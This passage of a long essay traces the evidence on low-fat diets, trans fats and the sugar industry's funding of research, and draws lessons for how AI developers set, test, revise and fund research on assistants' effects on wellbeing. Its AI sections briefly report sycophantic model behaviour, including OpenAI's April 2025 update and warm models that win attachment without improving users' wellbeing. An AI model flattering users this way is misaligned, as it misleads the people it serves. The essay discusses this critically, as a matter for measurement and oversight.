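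The two groups had the same rates of heart disease and stroke after an average of 8.1 years, according to *Dietary Fats and Chronic Noncommunicable Diseases*. Breast cancer was 8% less common in the diet group, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.09). The diet did not lower the risk of colorectal cancer or of cancer overall either (Ligibel, 2019, *Is It Time to Give Breast Cancer Patients a Prescription*).

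This was strong evidence against the claim that eating less fat of every kind prevents heart disease in older women. But the women had been getting at least 32% of their calories from fat, so they needed to cut at least 12 percentage points to reach the target, and they cut only 8.2. They also cut both saturated and unsaturated fats. The trial therefore provides little evidence about replacing butter with vegetable oil, which is closer to what the heart association had suggested in 1961.

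A possible benefit appeared much later. *Low-fat dietary pattern and dietary advanced glycation end-products intake* reports that deaths from breast cancer were 21% lower in the diet group over 20 years of follow-up (95% confidence interval 3% to 36%). The researchers examined many outcomes and this one only just reached significance, so it may be due to chance. If the benefit is real, anyone who decided based on the 2006 results alone would have missed it.

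The trial also bears on the popular claim that low-fat diets were partly to blame for obesity. Taubes raised this possibility, noting that obesity rose sharply after the government began promoting the diets. The women on the trial's diet lost 3% of their weight in the first year, though *Weight loss, diet composition and breast cancer incidence and outcome in postmenopausal women* reports that the difference between the groups shrank over time. So a low-fat diet with regular coaching doesn't seem to make people fat. Most Americans instead got a slogan and, by Taubes's count, more than 15,000 reduced-fat products, many of them full of sugar and starch.

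### What people eat instead

People who cut fat without cutting calories have to eat more of something else, and much of the effect on their health depends on what that is. In 2009 Marianne Jakobsen and colleagues pooled eleven studies that had followed people's diets and health for years. Replacing 5% of calories from saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat was associated with 13% fewer heart attacks and other coronary events, and replacing it with carbohydrate with slightly more. These people chose their own diets, so confounding may explain part of the result, but randomised trials give some support. A 2020 Cochrane review found that cutting saturated fat for at least two years reduced cardiovascular events by about 17%, with little effect on deaths.

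Most of this research uses blood cholesterol as the surrogate endpoint, but changes in cholesterol have not always predicted changes in health. In the Minnesota Coronary Experiment, which ran from 1968 to 1973 in hospitals and a nursing home, researchers replaced much of the saturated fat in people's meals with corn oil. Cholesterol fell by about 14% in the corn oil group and 1% in the comparison group, but the corn oil group did not have fewer deaths. Most of the 9,400 participants left within a year, too soon for diet to affect a slow disease. The trial is therefore weak evidence about diet, but it is still a reason not to treat lower cholesterol as a benefit in itself.

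Later drug trials showed more clearly that improving a surrogate may not improve health. The drug torcetrapib raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol, by 72% and lowered LDL, the "bad" kind, by 25%. Pfizer stopped its trial of 15,000 patients in 2006 because 93 people had died on the drug and only 59 without it. Statins also lower LDL, but they do prevent heart attacks. Evidence that a surrogate works therefore applies first to the method used to change it. If a developer found that one kind of training raised users' ratings for clarity and left them better off, the developer would need to check again before relying on those ratings with another kind of training.

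Trans fats were the worst of the substitutions. Manufacturers made margarine by partially hydrogenating vegetable oil, which hardens it and creates these fats. *Technology as servant, and other stories* (2014) recounts how the biochemist Ross Hume Hall warned in a 1974 book that North Americans had become unwitting subjects of a massive experiment. The Senate committee had listed hydrogenation among the unanswered questions about heart disease. In 1990 Ronald Mensink and Martijn Katan fed 59 people three diets for three weeks each, and found that trans fats raised LDL almost as much as saturated fats and lowered HDL. The US required food labels to list trans fats from 2006, and in 2015 the Food and Drug Administration decided to remove their main source from the food supply.

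In the rule, C was not close to zero for people who replaced butter with hard margarine. An adviser who puts C at 0.2 when it is really 4 will use a threshold of 0.05 instead of 0.5, and advice given at p = 0.4 will then do more harm than good on average. Hegsted's statement that nobody could identify a risk was a fair report of the evidence, but nobody had looked very hard for one. The committee could easily have reduced the danger by recommending liquid oils until someone had answered its own question about hydrogenation.

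### What officials reversed and what they kept

| Subject | Dietary Goals, 1977 | Later official advice |
|---|---|---|
| Total fat | About 30% of calories | 20–35% in 2005; no headline limit from 2015 |
| Cholesterol in food | About 300 mg a day | No numerical limit from 2015 |
| Saturated fat | About 10% of calories | Still 10% in 2026 |
| Dairy | Low-fat, except for young children | Full-fat in 2026 |

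Experts have reversed only part of their advice on fat. The departments loosened the cap on total fat a year before the Women's Health Initiative reported, largely because researchers had learned that the type of fat matters more than the amount. They dropped the cholesterol limit because cholesterol in food has only a modest effect on most people's blood cholesterol, a conclusion Canada's health department had already reached in October 1977. The limit on saturated fat has lasted because saturated fat clearly raises LDL, and LDL has proved a more reliable surrogate than most.

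Changing the advice took longer than the evidence required. In Taubes's history, the Harvard epidemiologist Walter Willett complains that officials demanded a high level of proof to change recommendations that had never had a high level of proof behind them. It can be reasonable to require somewhat more evidence for changing advice than for issuing it, since constant revision confuses people. But officials should state that reason rather than hold the later view to a higher standard by default.

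The newest edition, for 2025–2030, has a different problem. The two Secretaries kept the 10% limit on saturated fat but recommended full-fat dairy, and they listed butter and beef tallow as further options for cooking, after oils such as olive oil. A comparison by the consumer group CSPI (2022) shows that earlier editions had moved the other way on dairy, from recommending milk, cheese and yogurt of any kind to recommending fat-free or low-fat versions.

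On 2,000 calories a day, the 10% limit on saturated fat allows 200 calories, or about 22 grams. Two cups of whole milk and an ounce and a half of cheddar, which make up the recommended three servings of dairy, contain about 17 grams. A tablespoon of butter adds 7, for a total of 24 before any meat, eggs or oil. Someone who chose three cups of milk, skipped the butter and ate mostly fish and beans could stay under the limit. Palacios (2026), who served on the advisory committee whose report the Secretaries set aside, describes working out a typical menu from the new advice and going well above the limit. Stanford Medicine's *What the 2025–2030 Dietary Guidelines Get Right* calls the advice internally inconsistent.

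The Secretaries respond that cutting highly processed foods will help people meet the limit. This is true because pizza and desserts contain a lot of saturated fat. The evidence on dairy is also less settled than the old advice implied. The American College of Cardiology's *How Do the 2025-2030 Dietary Guidelines For Americans Measure Up* (2026) notes that studies have not linked dairy foods to higher cardiovascular risk, even though cheese raises LDL compared with unsaturated fats. It finds no such support for promoting butter or tallow. The Secretaries could have argued for treating dairy fat separately, or kept both the limit and the low-fat advice that went with it. Instead, they kept the limit but changed the recommended foods, which left school cooks and families to resolve the conflict.

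### Revising an assistant's target

Changing a target that people already live with has a cost of its own, which the threshold rule can include. Let q be the probability that a new target is better than the old one, B the gain if it is, C the loss if it isn't, and S the cost of switching, which users pay either way. The change is worth making when

q > (C + S)/(B + C)

With B = 4, C = 1 and S = 1, the threshold is 0.4, twice what it would be without the burden of switching (S = 0). A developer can lower the threshold by making changes easier for users or by catching bad changes early.

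It helps to publish each version of the target with a date, a list of changes and the reasons for them. Critics of the 2026 dietary advice could show what had changed because the earlier editions were public. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their specifications too, but the text is only part of the target. OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 came from changes in training, not in the Model Spec. A useful record would also include when the company added or reweighted a reward signal, and which version it used to train each model.

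The developer should also decide in advance what evidence will trigger a review. The Dietary Guidelines are revised every five years, but sixteen years passed between Mensink and Katan's experiment and the labelling of trans fats. A company could commit to reviewing its target whenever a trial finds that users' emotional health has fallen by a stated amount. But if it tracks 20 independent measures, each at the usual 5% significance level, it has a 64% chance of at least one alarm even when nothing has changed. If it requires the same measure to fail again in a fresh sample, the chance drops to about 5%. Waiting for the second sample is reasonable for a change in tone. For replies to suicidal users, where a missed harm could be fatal, the company should act on the first alarm.

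Rerunning tests after each update shows whether the assistant has changed only if the tests stay the same. Nutritionists face the same problem with the Healthy Eating Index, which federal scientists revise to match new editions of the Dietary Guidelines. To know whether diets have improved over twenty years, researchers have to score all of them with one version of the index. A company that revises its target should likewise score the old and new models on both the old and new tests. It should also keep some questions out of training, because otherwise a better score may only mean that the model has learned the test.

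Staged release limits the damage from a mistake. After the April rollback, OpenAI said it would invite some users to test new models before launch and would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release. Volunteers are useful for finding faults, but they differ from other users, so a company measuring an effect on wellbeing needs to choose people at random, and needs thousands of them if the effect is small. The company could then widen the release in steps and keep a random group, with their consent, on the old version for several more months to look for slower harms. Governments can't easily stage dietary advice, which reaches everybody at once. Staged release delays improvements for some users, so it makes little sense for an urgent repair.

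### When users want the old assistant back

OpenAI learned how disruptive switching models can be when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025. Many users protested immediately. Some had built their work around the old model, and others wrote that they had lost a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying users, and the company soon made GPT-5 warmer. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

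The protest showed that losing GPT-4o hurt users, but it's much less clear that the model had been good for them. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people grew attached to warm models that did not measurably improve their emotional health. Parfit's addicts would also protest if someone took away their drug. But people also grieve when they lose good things, and some users may have relied on GPT-4o in ways they would endorse on reflection. The protesters were a self-selected group, so we can't tell from the volume of complaints how common either case was.

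OpenAI could have learned more by replacing the model for a random group first and asking them about it several months later. First reactions can mislead because tastes adapt. In a 1982 study, Mary Bertino and colleagues put young adults on a low-salt diet for five months, and the participants came to prefer less salt in their soup and crackers. Complaints in the first week would have exaggerated their loss. Whatever such a study found, OpenAI could have spared people a sudden loss at fairly low cost by announcing the removal in advance and keeping both models available for a period.

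Adaptation creates a harder problem for testing the target. Suppose that a year with an encouraging assistant teaches people to value encouragement, and a year with a candid one teaches them to value candour. Their ratings out of 10 might look like this:

| Who is rating | Encouraging assistant | Candid assistant |
|---|---|---|
| People used to encouragement | 8 | 5 |
| People used to candour | 5 | 8 |

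A company that surveyed only its own users would find that its target was right, whichever one it had chosen. Assistants may well shift people's standards. Ibrahim and colleagues give this as the reason users of a sycophantic model were less satisfied with other people's company. Patients also often judge their quality of life by different standards after a long illness, which health researchers call *response shift*. One way to detect it is to ask people at the end of a study to rate their earlier state again by their current standards, and compare that with their original rating. The method relies on memory, which has its own biases.

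Nutrition researchers have an easier time here because they can count heart attacks. The closest equivalents for an assistant are facts about a user's life, such as how often they see friends or whether they had the conversation they were putting off, but someone still has to judge whether those things are good for that user. A developer can also ask people before they start what they would count as a good year, and later judge the assistant by their answers. This protects users from an assistant that wins approval by changing their standards, but it would also count against one that helped them find better standards. If the user with the uncertain romance says in January that they want to know where they stand, and in December that they are glad they never found out, the change could be wisdom or the effect of sixty evenings of comfort. If a developer sees the same change in many users,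 and more often with one version of the assistant than another, they have good reason to read that version's replies.

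## Who pays for the evidence: sugar, social media and AI

Only the developer can read those replies, and it decides whether anyone else hears about them. Developers also fund or take part in much of the research on whether AI assistants are good for people. The sugar industry had similar advantages in the 1960s. Some of its private letters survive in a university archive, among the papers of Roger Adams, a chemist who advised it. Historians have used such records to document how an industry can influence science by paying for an interpretation of existing studies, letting a result go unpublished, or helping to choose the questions that researchers study.

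### A review for the sugar industry

By 1965 several studies had linked sucrose, or table sugar, to heart disease. The Sugar Research Foundation, a trade body, asked a group of Harvard nutritionists to review the evidence and eventually paid them $6,500, about $49,000 in 2016 dollars. One of them was Mark Hegsted, who later advised the Senate on its dietary goals. *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* (Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz, 2016) reconstructed the arrangement from the foundation's documents. The foundation set the review's objective, sent articles to include and received drafts. John Hickson, its vice president of research, told Hegsted he was particularly interested in the claims against sucrose. Hegsted replied that the group would cover the subject "as well as we can". After reading a late draft, Hickson wrote that it was "quite what we had in mind".

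The review appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1967. It played down the evidence against sugar and concluded that cutting fat was "no doubt" the best dietary way to prevent heart disease, according to MPR News' *50 years ago, sugar industry quietly paid scientists to point blame* (2016). It did not mention the foundation's funding, and the journal did not require authors to disclose conflicts of interest until 1984. The Sugar Association, which grew out of the foundation, told reporters in 2016 that the foundation should have been more transparent but that disclosure was not the norm at the time.

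### Influence, bias and effect

News coverage often reduced this history to the accusation that the sugar industry had shifted the blame for heart disease from sugar to fat. That accusation combines three claims: the industry tried to influence science, the review was biased, and policy changed as a result. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

The letters leave little doubt that the industry tried to influence the evidence. A trade body with a stated interest in the outcome chose the topic, the authors and some of the reading. The main critics of Kearns's work accept that the trade body paid.

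Those critics, the historians David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer, dispute the other two claims. Their article in *Science*, summarised in CUNY SPH's *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018), depends heavily on the order of events. Before the sugar industry funded it, Hegsted's group had just finished a study, paid for by the dairy industry, in which saturated fat raised people's cholesterol and sugar had little effect. The result dismayed the dairy industry. The sugar industry then learned of the findings and paid the group to elaborate on them. Johns and Oppenheimer add that food companies funded scientists on both sides of the argument. Johns (2023), in *Science AMA Series*, an archived public discussion from 2018, said that neither historian had industry funding for work on the article.

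*Science* printed an exchange of letters that May. In *The sugar industry's influence on policy*, Kearns, Schmidt and Apollonio (2018) wrote with Stanton Glantz that the historians had criticised news stories, press releases and a podcast instead of their peer-reviewed papers. They repeated their finding that the Harvard authors had judged the evidence against sugar more harshly than the evidence against fat. In their view, Hegsted's willingness to displease his meat and dairy sponsors had no bearing on whether his review of sugar was biased.

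Johns and Oppenheimer answered that reviews in the mid-1960s normally mixed published findings with the authors' own opinions, so they would expect Hegsted's opinions to have shaped this one. They returned the charge of a double standard, saying that Kearns and her colleagues had described every contact with the sugar industry in detail while treating the review authors' beliefs and other funders as irrelevant. They also said nobody had produced evidence that the review would have been different without the sugar money.

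The two sides are partly answering different questions. Kearns and her colleagues ask whether the review treated sugar and fat evenly, and they have a good case that it didn't. Johns and Oppenheimer ask whether the money caused that, but documents can't establish what Hegsted would have written without it. A scientist who is already convinced can apply a double standard without being paid to. That does little to defend the foundation, which didn't need to change anyone's mind because it could find respected scientists whose findings already suited it and pay them to say more. Hickson's letters also directed the reviewers' attention to sugar, so even if the money didn't change Hegsted's view, it probably affected how much he wrote about it.

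The claim about policy is the weakest of the three. In their letter, Kearns and colleagues denied having concluded that the review "meaningfully shaped the course of dietary science and policy". Johns and Oppenheimer replied by quoting interviews in which members of the team said the review had helped to "derail the discussion about sugar for decades". The abstract of the 2016 paper falls between these positions, stating that the findings suggest the industry's research programme "successfully cast doubt about the hazards of sucrose".

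The dates suggest that the review didn't have a large effect. The American Heart Association had recommended less saturated fat in 1961, four years before the foundation commissioned the review. In 1977 the Senate committee that Hegsted advised urged Americans to cut their sugar by about 40%, and the first Dietary Guidelines, in 1980, told them to avoid too much of it. The review may still have had a smaller effect. The 1980 guidelines named tooth decay as the main hazard of sugar, so officials were paying little attention to its possible effects on the heart. There was also less evidence for those effects at the time, and the letters can't show how much of the neglect was due to the industry.

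### The rats in Birmingham

The foundation's next project concerned a result that was never published. Rats fed starch had lower blood cholesterol than rats fed sucrose, but an antibiotic raised cholesterol in the starch-fed rats and not in the sucrose-fed ones, which suggested that gut bacteria were involved. In 1968 the foundation hired W.F.R. Pover of the University of Birmingham to investigate this in Project 259. Although the Harvard review had given animal experiments little weight in judging sugar's risk to the heart, the foundation was evidently willing to learn from them privately.

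Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz (2017) describe the design in *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia*. Pover used rats that had no gut bacteria because they were raised in isolators. He fed some a high-sugar diet and measured their triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. He planned to then give the same rats ordinary bacteria and keep them on sugar. If their triglycerides rose only after that, bacteria would be the cause.

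In August 1970 Pover reported that triglycerides had fallen sharply in the germ-free rats on sugar, with no overlap between their levels and those of rats on a basic diet. In an earlier experiment, rats on the basic diet had also unexpectedly shown higher urine levels of a substance that inhibits beta-glucuronidase, an enzyme other researchers had linked to bladder cancer.

By then the foundation had spent $29,304 over 27 months, and Pover needed about 12 more weeks. In September, Hickson told sugar executives that the value of the project was "nil", and the foundation did not extend the funding. Kearns and colleagues could find no published results.

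The industry had a clear interest in keeping quiet. Under a 1958 law, evidence that a food caused cancer in animals was grounds for removing it from the federal list of foods recognised as safe. Officials had removed cyclamates, artificial sweeteners that competed with sugar, in October 1969 because of bladder tumours in rats. But Pover had not shown that sugar caused tumours. His basic diet contained cereal, soya, fish meal and yeast, so it differed from the sugar diet in many ways, and he had not yet fed the germ-free rats starch. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows why the work went unpublished. Pover may have failed to find another sponsor, or finished and had nothing publishable. But the documents show that the foundation stopped paying shortly before the decisive step, when the early results looked bad for sugar, and they contain no sign that it thought the study was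 poor.

One missing rat study probably did little harm to science, but the problem is much worse when a sponsor can choose which of many results to publish. Suppose an AI assistant lowers wellbeing by 0.05 SD, and its developer runs 20 trials with 800 people in each group. About three of the trials will show a benefit by chance. If the developer publishes only those, the average published result will be a gain of about 0.03 SD. Readers would then believe that a harmful product was helping, even if every published trial was conducted and reported honestly.

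### A dental programme that left out food

The sugar industry could not plausibly deny that sugar rots teeth. In its 1950 annual report, the foundation said its dental research aimed to control decay "by methods other than restricting carbohydrate intake" (quoted in Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt, 2015, *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*). In the late 1960s, the foundation contributed $12,000 to a British project, funded mainly by chocolate and confectionery makers, to develop a vaccine against tooth decay and an enzyme to break up plaque.

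Meanwhile the US National Institute of Dental Research was planning a programme to eradicate tooth decay within a decade. One possible project was a standard test that would rank foods by how much decay they cause. Scientists wanted such a test, but it worried the industry because sugary foods were likely to rank worst.

In October 1969 the foundation held an expert meeting on dental research. Eight of the nine members of the institute's steering committee took part, while they were settling the government's priorities that same month. The ninth, Robert Fitzgerald, had done some of the research that made sucrose look especially harmful. The foundation then sent the institute a report on what to study. In its first call for proposals, published in 1971, the institute copied or closely paraphrased 78% of that report. Those passages made up 40% of the call's description of research priorities.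 The institute left out the test for ranking foods, even though a government workshop had discussed it a year earlier without opposition.

This copying doesn't prove that the industry changed the institute's position. Richard Greulich, a senior official at the institute, had already told a sugar industry symposium in September 1969 that eliminating sucrose was "not practical as a public health measure". Kearns and colleagues say it is unclear why the institute took that view. They had only one side's documents and could not interview the people involved. The industry may have persuaded officials, or it may have supplied text to officials who already agreed with it.

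The effect on policy is still easier to trace here than in the Harvard case. The institute awarded 17 contracts worth $3 million from the first call. By 1978 the plaque enzyme and phosphates added to food had both failed in human trials. Fluoride treatments and sealants worked well, and tooth decay in children fell by more than 30% during the 1970s, so a programme that ignored diet was still useful. But Basil Bibby, who had served on the steering committee, recalled in 1990 that the institute had approved only "one or two small research grants" on which foods cause decay. In 1978 the Federal Trade Commission proposed limits on advertising such foods to children. The proposal failed mainly because of industry lobbying, but the lack of an accepted test for identifying these foods also made it harder to defend.

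### Whether funding predicts conclusions

Three cases from one industry can't show how common such influence is, so researchers collect many studies of one subject, classify their conclusions and compare those with and without industry ties. *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias* (Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues, 2013) did this for 17 systematic reviews of sugary drinks and weight gain, using two researchers who classified each review's conclusions without knowing who had paid for it. *The characteristics and extent of food industry involvement in peer-reviewed research articles* (Sacks, Riesenberg and colleagues, 2020) found industry involvement in 13.4% of 1,461 papers from ten leading nutrition journals. *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* (Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues, 2026) examined 500 studies of meat and health.

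| Source | Conclusion counted | With industry tie | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues | No clear link between sugary drinks and weight gain | 5 of 6 | 2 of 12 |
| Sacks and colleagues | Findings favourable to food companies | 55.6% | 9.7% |
| Teimouri and colleagues | Meat is good for health or harmless | 75% of industry-funded studies | 10% of independently funded studies |

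The numbers in the first row are small, and the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 19. The one review with a tie that found a link was supported by an institute for water research, which had no obvious reason to defend soft drinks. Teimouri and colleagues report that the odds of a favourable conclusion were 16 times as high for studies with any industry tie, though they describe such studies as 16 times more likely to reach one. Based on the percentages in the table, industry-funded studies were about seven times as likely to be favourable, while their odds of being favourable were about 25 times as high.

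Reviews' conclusions also vary with their sponsor. In *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, Daniele Mandrioli, Cristin Kearns and Lisa Bero compared reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and body weight. All four reviews funded by the sweetener industry reached favourable conclusions, and all four funded by its competitors reached unfavourable ones. Kearns is a party to the sugar dispute, and the team later corrected a mistake that had weakened its own case. Their *Correction* (2020) lowered the number of favourable reviews by authors without food industry ties from four of nine to one of nine, compared with 18 of 22 by authors with ties.

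Across nutrition research as a whole, the effect looks much smaller. *Association of Industry Sponsorship With Outcomes of Nutrition Studies* (2016), by Nicholas Chartres and colleagues, combined eight reports covering 340 studies. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.31 times as likely to reach a conclusion that favoured the sponsor, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.99 to 1.72, so the difference could be due to chance. None of the five reports that examined the quality of methods found that sponsored studies were worse.

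These results are compatible if sponsorship matters most when a product is under attack, as sugary drinks were, and little in routine work. The finding on quality suggests looking for causes other than flawed methods. A meat company can get favourable conclusions from sound research by paying for studies of iron and protein instead of bowel cancer. *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* cites Alice Fabbri's analysis, which found that research sponsored by Coca-Cola and Mars tended to favour solutions that suited the companies. Comparing conclusions therefore can't show whether sponsorship biased the interpretation of results or the choice of research questions.

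Kearns and her co-authors recommended in 2016 that policymakers consider giving industry-funded studies less weight. The size of the reduction should depend on what a study found. In an invented example, an independent reviewer reports harm for 80% of harmful products and 20% of harmless ones, while a reviewer with industry ties reports harm for 20% and 5%. A reader who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance of harm should lower it to 20% if the independent reviewer reports no harm, but only to about 46% if the reviewer with industry ties reports none. A report of harm from either reviewer should raise the chance to 80%, so ignoring sponsored research altogether would waste useful evidence. The dairy industry's study of butter was informative partly because its sponsor disliked the result.

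### Meta's stopped study

A more recent dispute about unpublished results concerns wellbeing. In 2019 or 2020 (reports differ), Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a study called Project Mercury, in which people stopped using Facebook. American school districts that are suing Meta described the study in a court filing in November 2025. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), the filing quotes internal documents saying that people who stopped for a week "reported lower feelings of depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison".

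The school districts allege that Meta then ended the work, did not publish it, and told Congress that it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. In quotations that the districts' lawyers selected to support their case, one employee insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, and another worried about looking like tobacco companies that knew cigarettes were bad and kept it to themselves.

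Meta says the study's method failed. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, gave the fullest account in posts quoted in Legal Reader's *Lawsuit* (2025). He said the study was a pilot to test whether researchers could separate the effect of leaving Facebook from people's expectations about leaving it. According to Stone, they could not, and the pilot showed only that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it, so Meta did not go on to the larger study.

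This is a serious objection, and it applies equally to Zhao and colleagues' trial of giving up AI. But it is a better reason to redesign a study than to keep its results private, because Meta could have published the figures along with its doubts about them. If Meta wrote down before the pilot what result would count as a failure, that document would be strong evidence for its account. Without such a document, outsiders can't easily tell whether Meta stopped because the method had failed or because it disliked the results.

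Two published trials agree with the reported direction of Project Mercury's result, which makes it less likely that the pilot's finding was a fluke. In 2018 Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks and found that this improved their wellbeing by about 0.09 SD. In a larger study before the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta found that six weeks away improved users' emotional state by about 0.06 SD for Facebook and 0.04 SD for Instagram, compared with people who left for only one week. These trials can't settle Meta's objection, because their participants also knew what they had given up. The effects are also too small to support the strongest claims about Facebook's harm to the average adult.

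Later court cases have dealt with much broader questions. In March 2026 jurors found Meta and Google liable for harming a teenager's mental health and awarded $6 million, according to Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial*. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that a federal judge later approved a $17.1 billion settlement between Meta and 29 states that had accused it of hiding harms to young people. Neither the verdict, which concerned one teenager, nor the settlement shows whether the pilot's method was sound.

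Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* describes unredacted documents from the litigation in which Meta resisted proposals from its own staff to study teenagers' health. Meta also set a goal of getting academics to "turn against" Jonathan Haidt, a professor who links social media to worsening mental health. In Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*, a senior Meta analyst argues to a Tennessee jury against publishing user research, because he had seen people misrepresent it after a famous leak. He has a point about incentives. A company that studies harm creates documents that can be leaked or used against it in court, so rules that punish only concealment could lead companies to do less research.

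### Who pays for research on AI and wellbeing

AI developers could use any of the sugar industry's three methods, and they have more control over the evidence than it did. Researchers could buy sugar and feed it to rats without the industry's help, but only OpenAI can see how hundreds of millions of people talk to ChatGPT. Outside researchers can recruit volunteers for a trial, as most of those in the earlier section on trials did, but they can't look back through years of conversations to see who became lonelier.

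Companies do sometimes publish unwelcome results from such data. In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released two studies on emotional use of ChatGPT. OpenAI's staff ran an automated analysis of more than three million conversations, and the two teams followed nearly 1,000 people for four weeks. People who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. Since they chose how much to use it, this doesn't show that ChatGPT made them lonely. But the finding reflected badly on OpenAI, which by the reasoning above makes it more credible. Outsiders still could not repeat the analysis of the conversations or learn which other analyses OpenAI had tried.

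Developers also employ people who write about what wellbeing should mean. *Positive Alignment*, for example, has some developer employees among its authors. Their employers could benefit if people came to see assistants as a source of flourishing. However, the paper also calls for many independent centres of oversight, which would leave those companies with less control. Readers can judge its argument without having to trust the people who wrote it. They depend much more on the researchers' honesty in a trial such as the one of the Flourish app, where some of the researchers have a financial stake in the product. That stake is a reason to want an independent repeat of the trial, but it is not evidence that anyone biased the results.

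Funders outside the AI industry have aims too. A Templeton grant supported the paper by Anderson and colleagues on training assistants for long-term wellbeing. The charities founded by the investor John Templeton have long funded research on character, purpose and religion, so they may make it easier to study those parts of a good life than, say, pleasure or income. This could influence which topics get studied even if the grant changed nothing in the paper. The paper is neutral between doctrines of wellbeing, which would be surprising if the funder had imposed its own.

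The Flourishing AI Benchmark, which includes a score for faith, has a closer connection between sponsor and content. Gloo has religious customers, so it would gain if developers came to treat faith as a standard measure. Because those customers care about faith, Gloo may also have noticed something that secular researchers overlooked. Hilliard and colleagues published the scores and the formula, so a reader who disagrees with including faith can recalculate the result without it, which is more useful to that reader than any statement about their motives.

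Trials of AI and wellbeing are too few and too varied for anyone to repeat the comparison that Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues made for sugary drinks. Some of the largest also had public backing, with researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute working on the trials by Luettgau and colleagues and by Kirk and colleagues. If journals start requiring authors to declare funding, employment, shares and free access to models in a standard form now, someone will be able to make the comparison in a few years.

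### Testing the remedies

Three reforms come up often in discussions of sponsored research. *Preregistration* means publishing the question, the measures and the planned analysis before collecting data. *Outside data access* lets independent researchers analyse a company's records. *Pooled funding* combines money from several companies, or from companies and a government, in a fund that others manage. The sugar cases give some idea of what each could have prevented.

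| | Slanted interpretation | Unpublished results | Steered agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preregistration | Helps if it fixes how to weigh the evidence | Exposes the missing study, but not its result | No help |
| Outside data access | Lets critics redo the analysis | Lets others look for the same effect | Helps only with what the company records |
| Pooled funding | No sponsor picks the author | No sponsor can end the study alone | Depends on who picks the questions |

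For the Harvard review, a protocol would have been the most useful safeguard. If the reviewers had committed in advance to the same rules for accepting studies on sugar and fat, readers could have seen any departure from those rules. Disclosing the $6,500 would have made readers more suspicious without showing them which parts of the review to doubt. Pooled funding would have kept Hickson away from the drafts, but a neutral fund might well have chosen Hegsted anyway, since he was a leading expert, and his opinions would have been the same.

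If Project 259 had been registered, the public record would have shown a study of sugar in germ-free rats that began in 1968 and had no reported result. Someone would still have had to make the foundation or Pover report one, and experience with medicines suggests that this takes enforcement. US law requires many drug trials to post their results within a year of finishing, but when Nicholas DeVito and colleagues checked more than 4,000 of them in 2020, only 41% had done so on time. Industry sponsors did better than universities, so a commercial motive isn't the only reason results go missing. A developer could register its internal trials of wellbeing in the same way, and commit to a date for releasing the results even if it stops a trial early. If it is worried about revealing an unreleased product, it could keep the registration sealed until that date.

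The terms of data access limit what outside researchers can learn. In the 2020 election project, the academics preregistered their studies, took no pay from Meta and had the final say over what they published. But Meta's staff handled the raw data, and the academics could study only what Meta's systems and its agreement with them allowed. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, considered the work rigorous but called the arrangement "independence by permission". Conversations with an AI assistant are more private than most Facebook posts, which gives a developer a better reason to limit access but also a more plausible excuse for refusing it. As a compromise, outsiders could write the analysis and the company could run it on its own machines under inspection, releasing only the totals.

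The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, is an encouraging example of pooled funding. The US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers set it up in 1980 and split its core costs roughly equally. In the 1990s, industry critics challenged a Harvard study that had linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths, and demanded its data. Harvard gave the confidential records to a team chosen by the institute, and in 2000 the team reproduced the main results. This gave the critics the independent check they had asked for and protected the participants' privacy. A fund for research on AI and wellbeing could likewise choose an independent team to analyse a developer's conversation records while keeping them confidential.

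But taxpayers funded the dental programme, and the sugar industry still influenced its agenda. A pooled fund could have the same problem if its advisers also advise the companies, or if it relies on developers to tell it what is worth studying. Publishing every question the fund considers, with a reason for each one it rejects, would help. The dental institute never had to explain why the test for ranking foods disappeared between the 1970 workshop and the 1971 call for proposals. If it had, Bibby could have objected then instead of twenty years later.

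## Expert panels, their conflicts of interest and who can overrule them

An objection from Bibby might have changed nothing, because officials who ask experts for advice can usually ignore it. After the 2025 Dietary Guidelines advisory committee submitted its scientific report in December 2024, the departments invited public comments for 60 days and scheduled a public meeting, according to ODPHP, the HHS office for disease prevention. The two Secretaries could then adopt, change or reject the committee's advice.

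An advisory panel can fail because its members have conflicts of interest, or because officials disregard its good advice. Requiring officials to follow the panel can make the first problem worse, because a company would then gain more from having friends on it. Appointing only people without industry ties might achieve very little if officials could still ignore them.

### Ties on the 2020 and 2025 committees

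In *Conflicts of interest for members of the US 2020 dietary guidelines advisory*, Mialon, Serodio and colleagues (2022) searched publications, CVs and websites for links between the 20 members of the 2020 committee and the food and drug industries. They found at least one link for 19 members, with no time limit or minimum sum. They counted a relationship five times if a member disclosed it in five different years, and they counted a company's funding of a study as a link for any committee member who co-wrote it.

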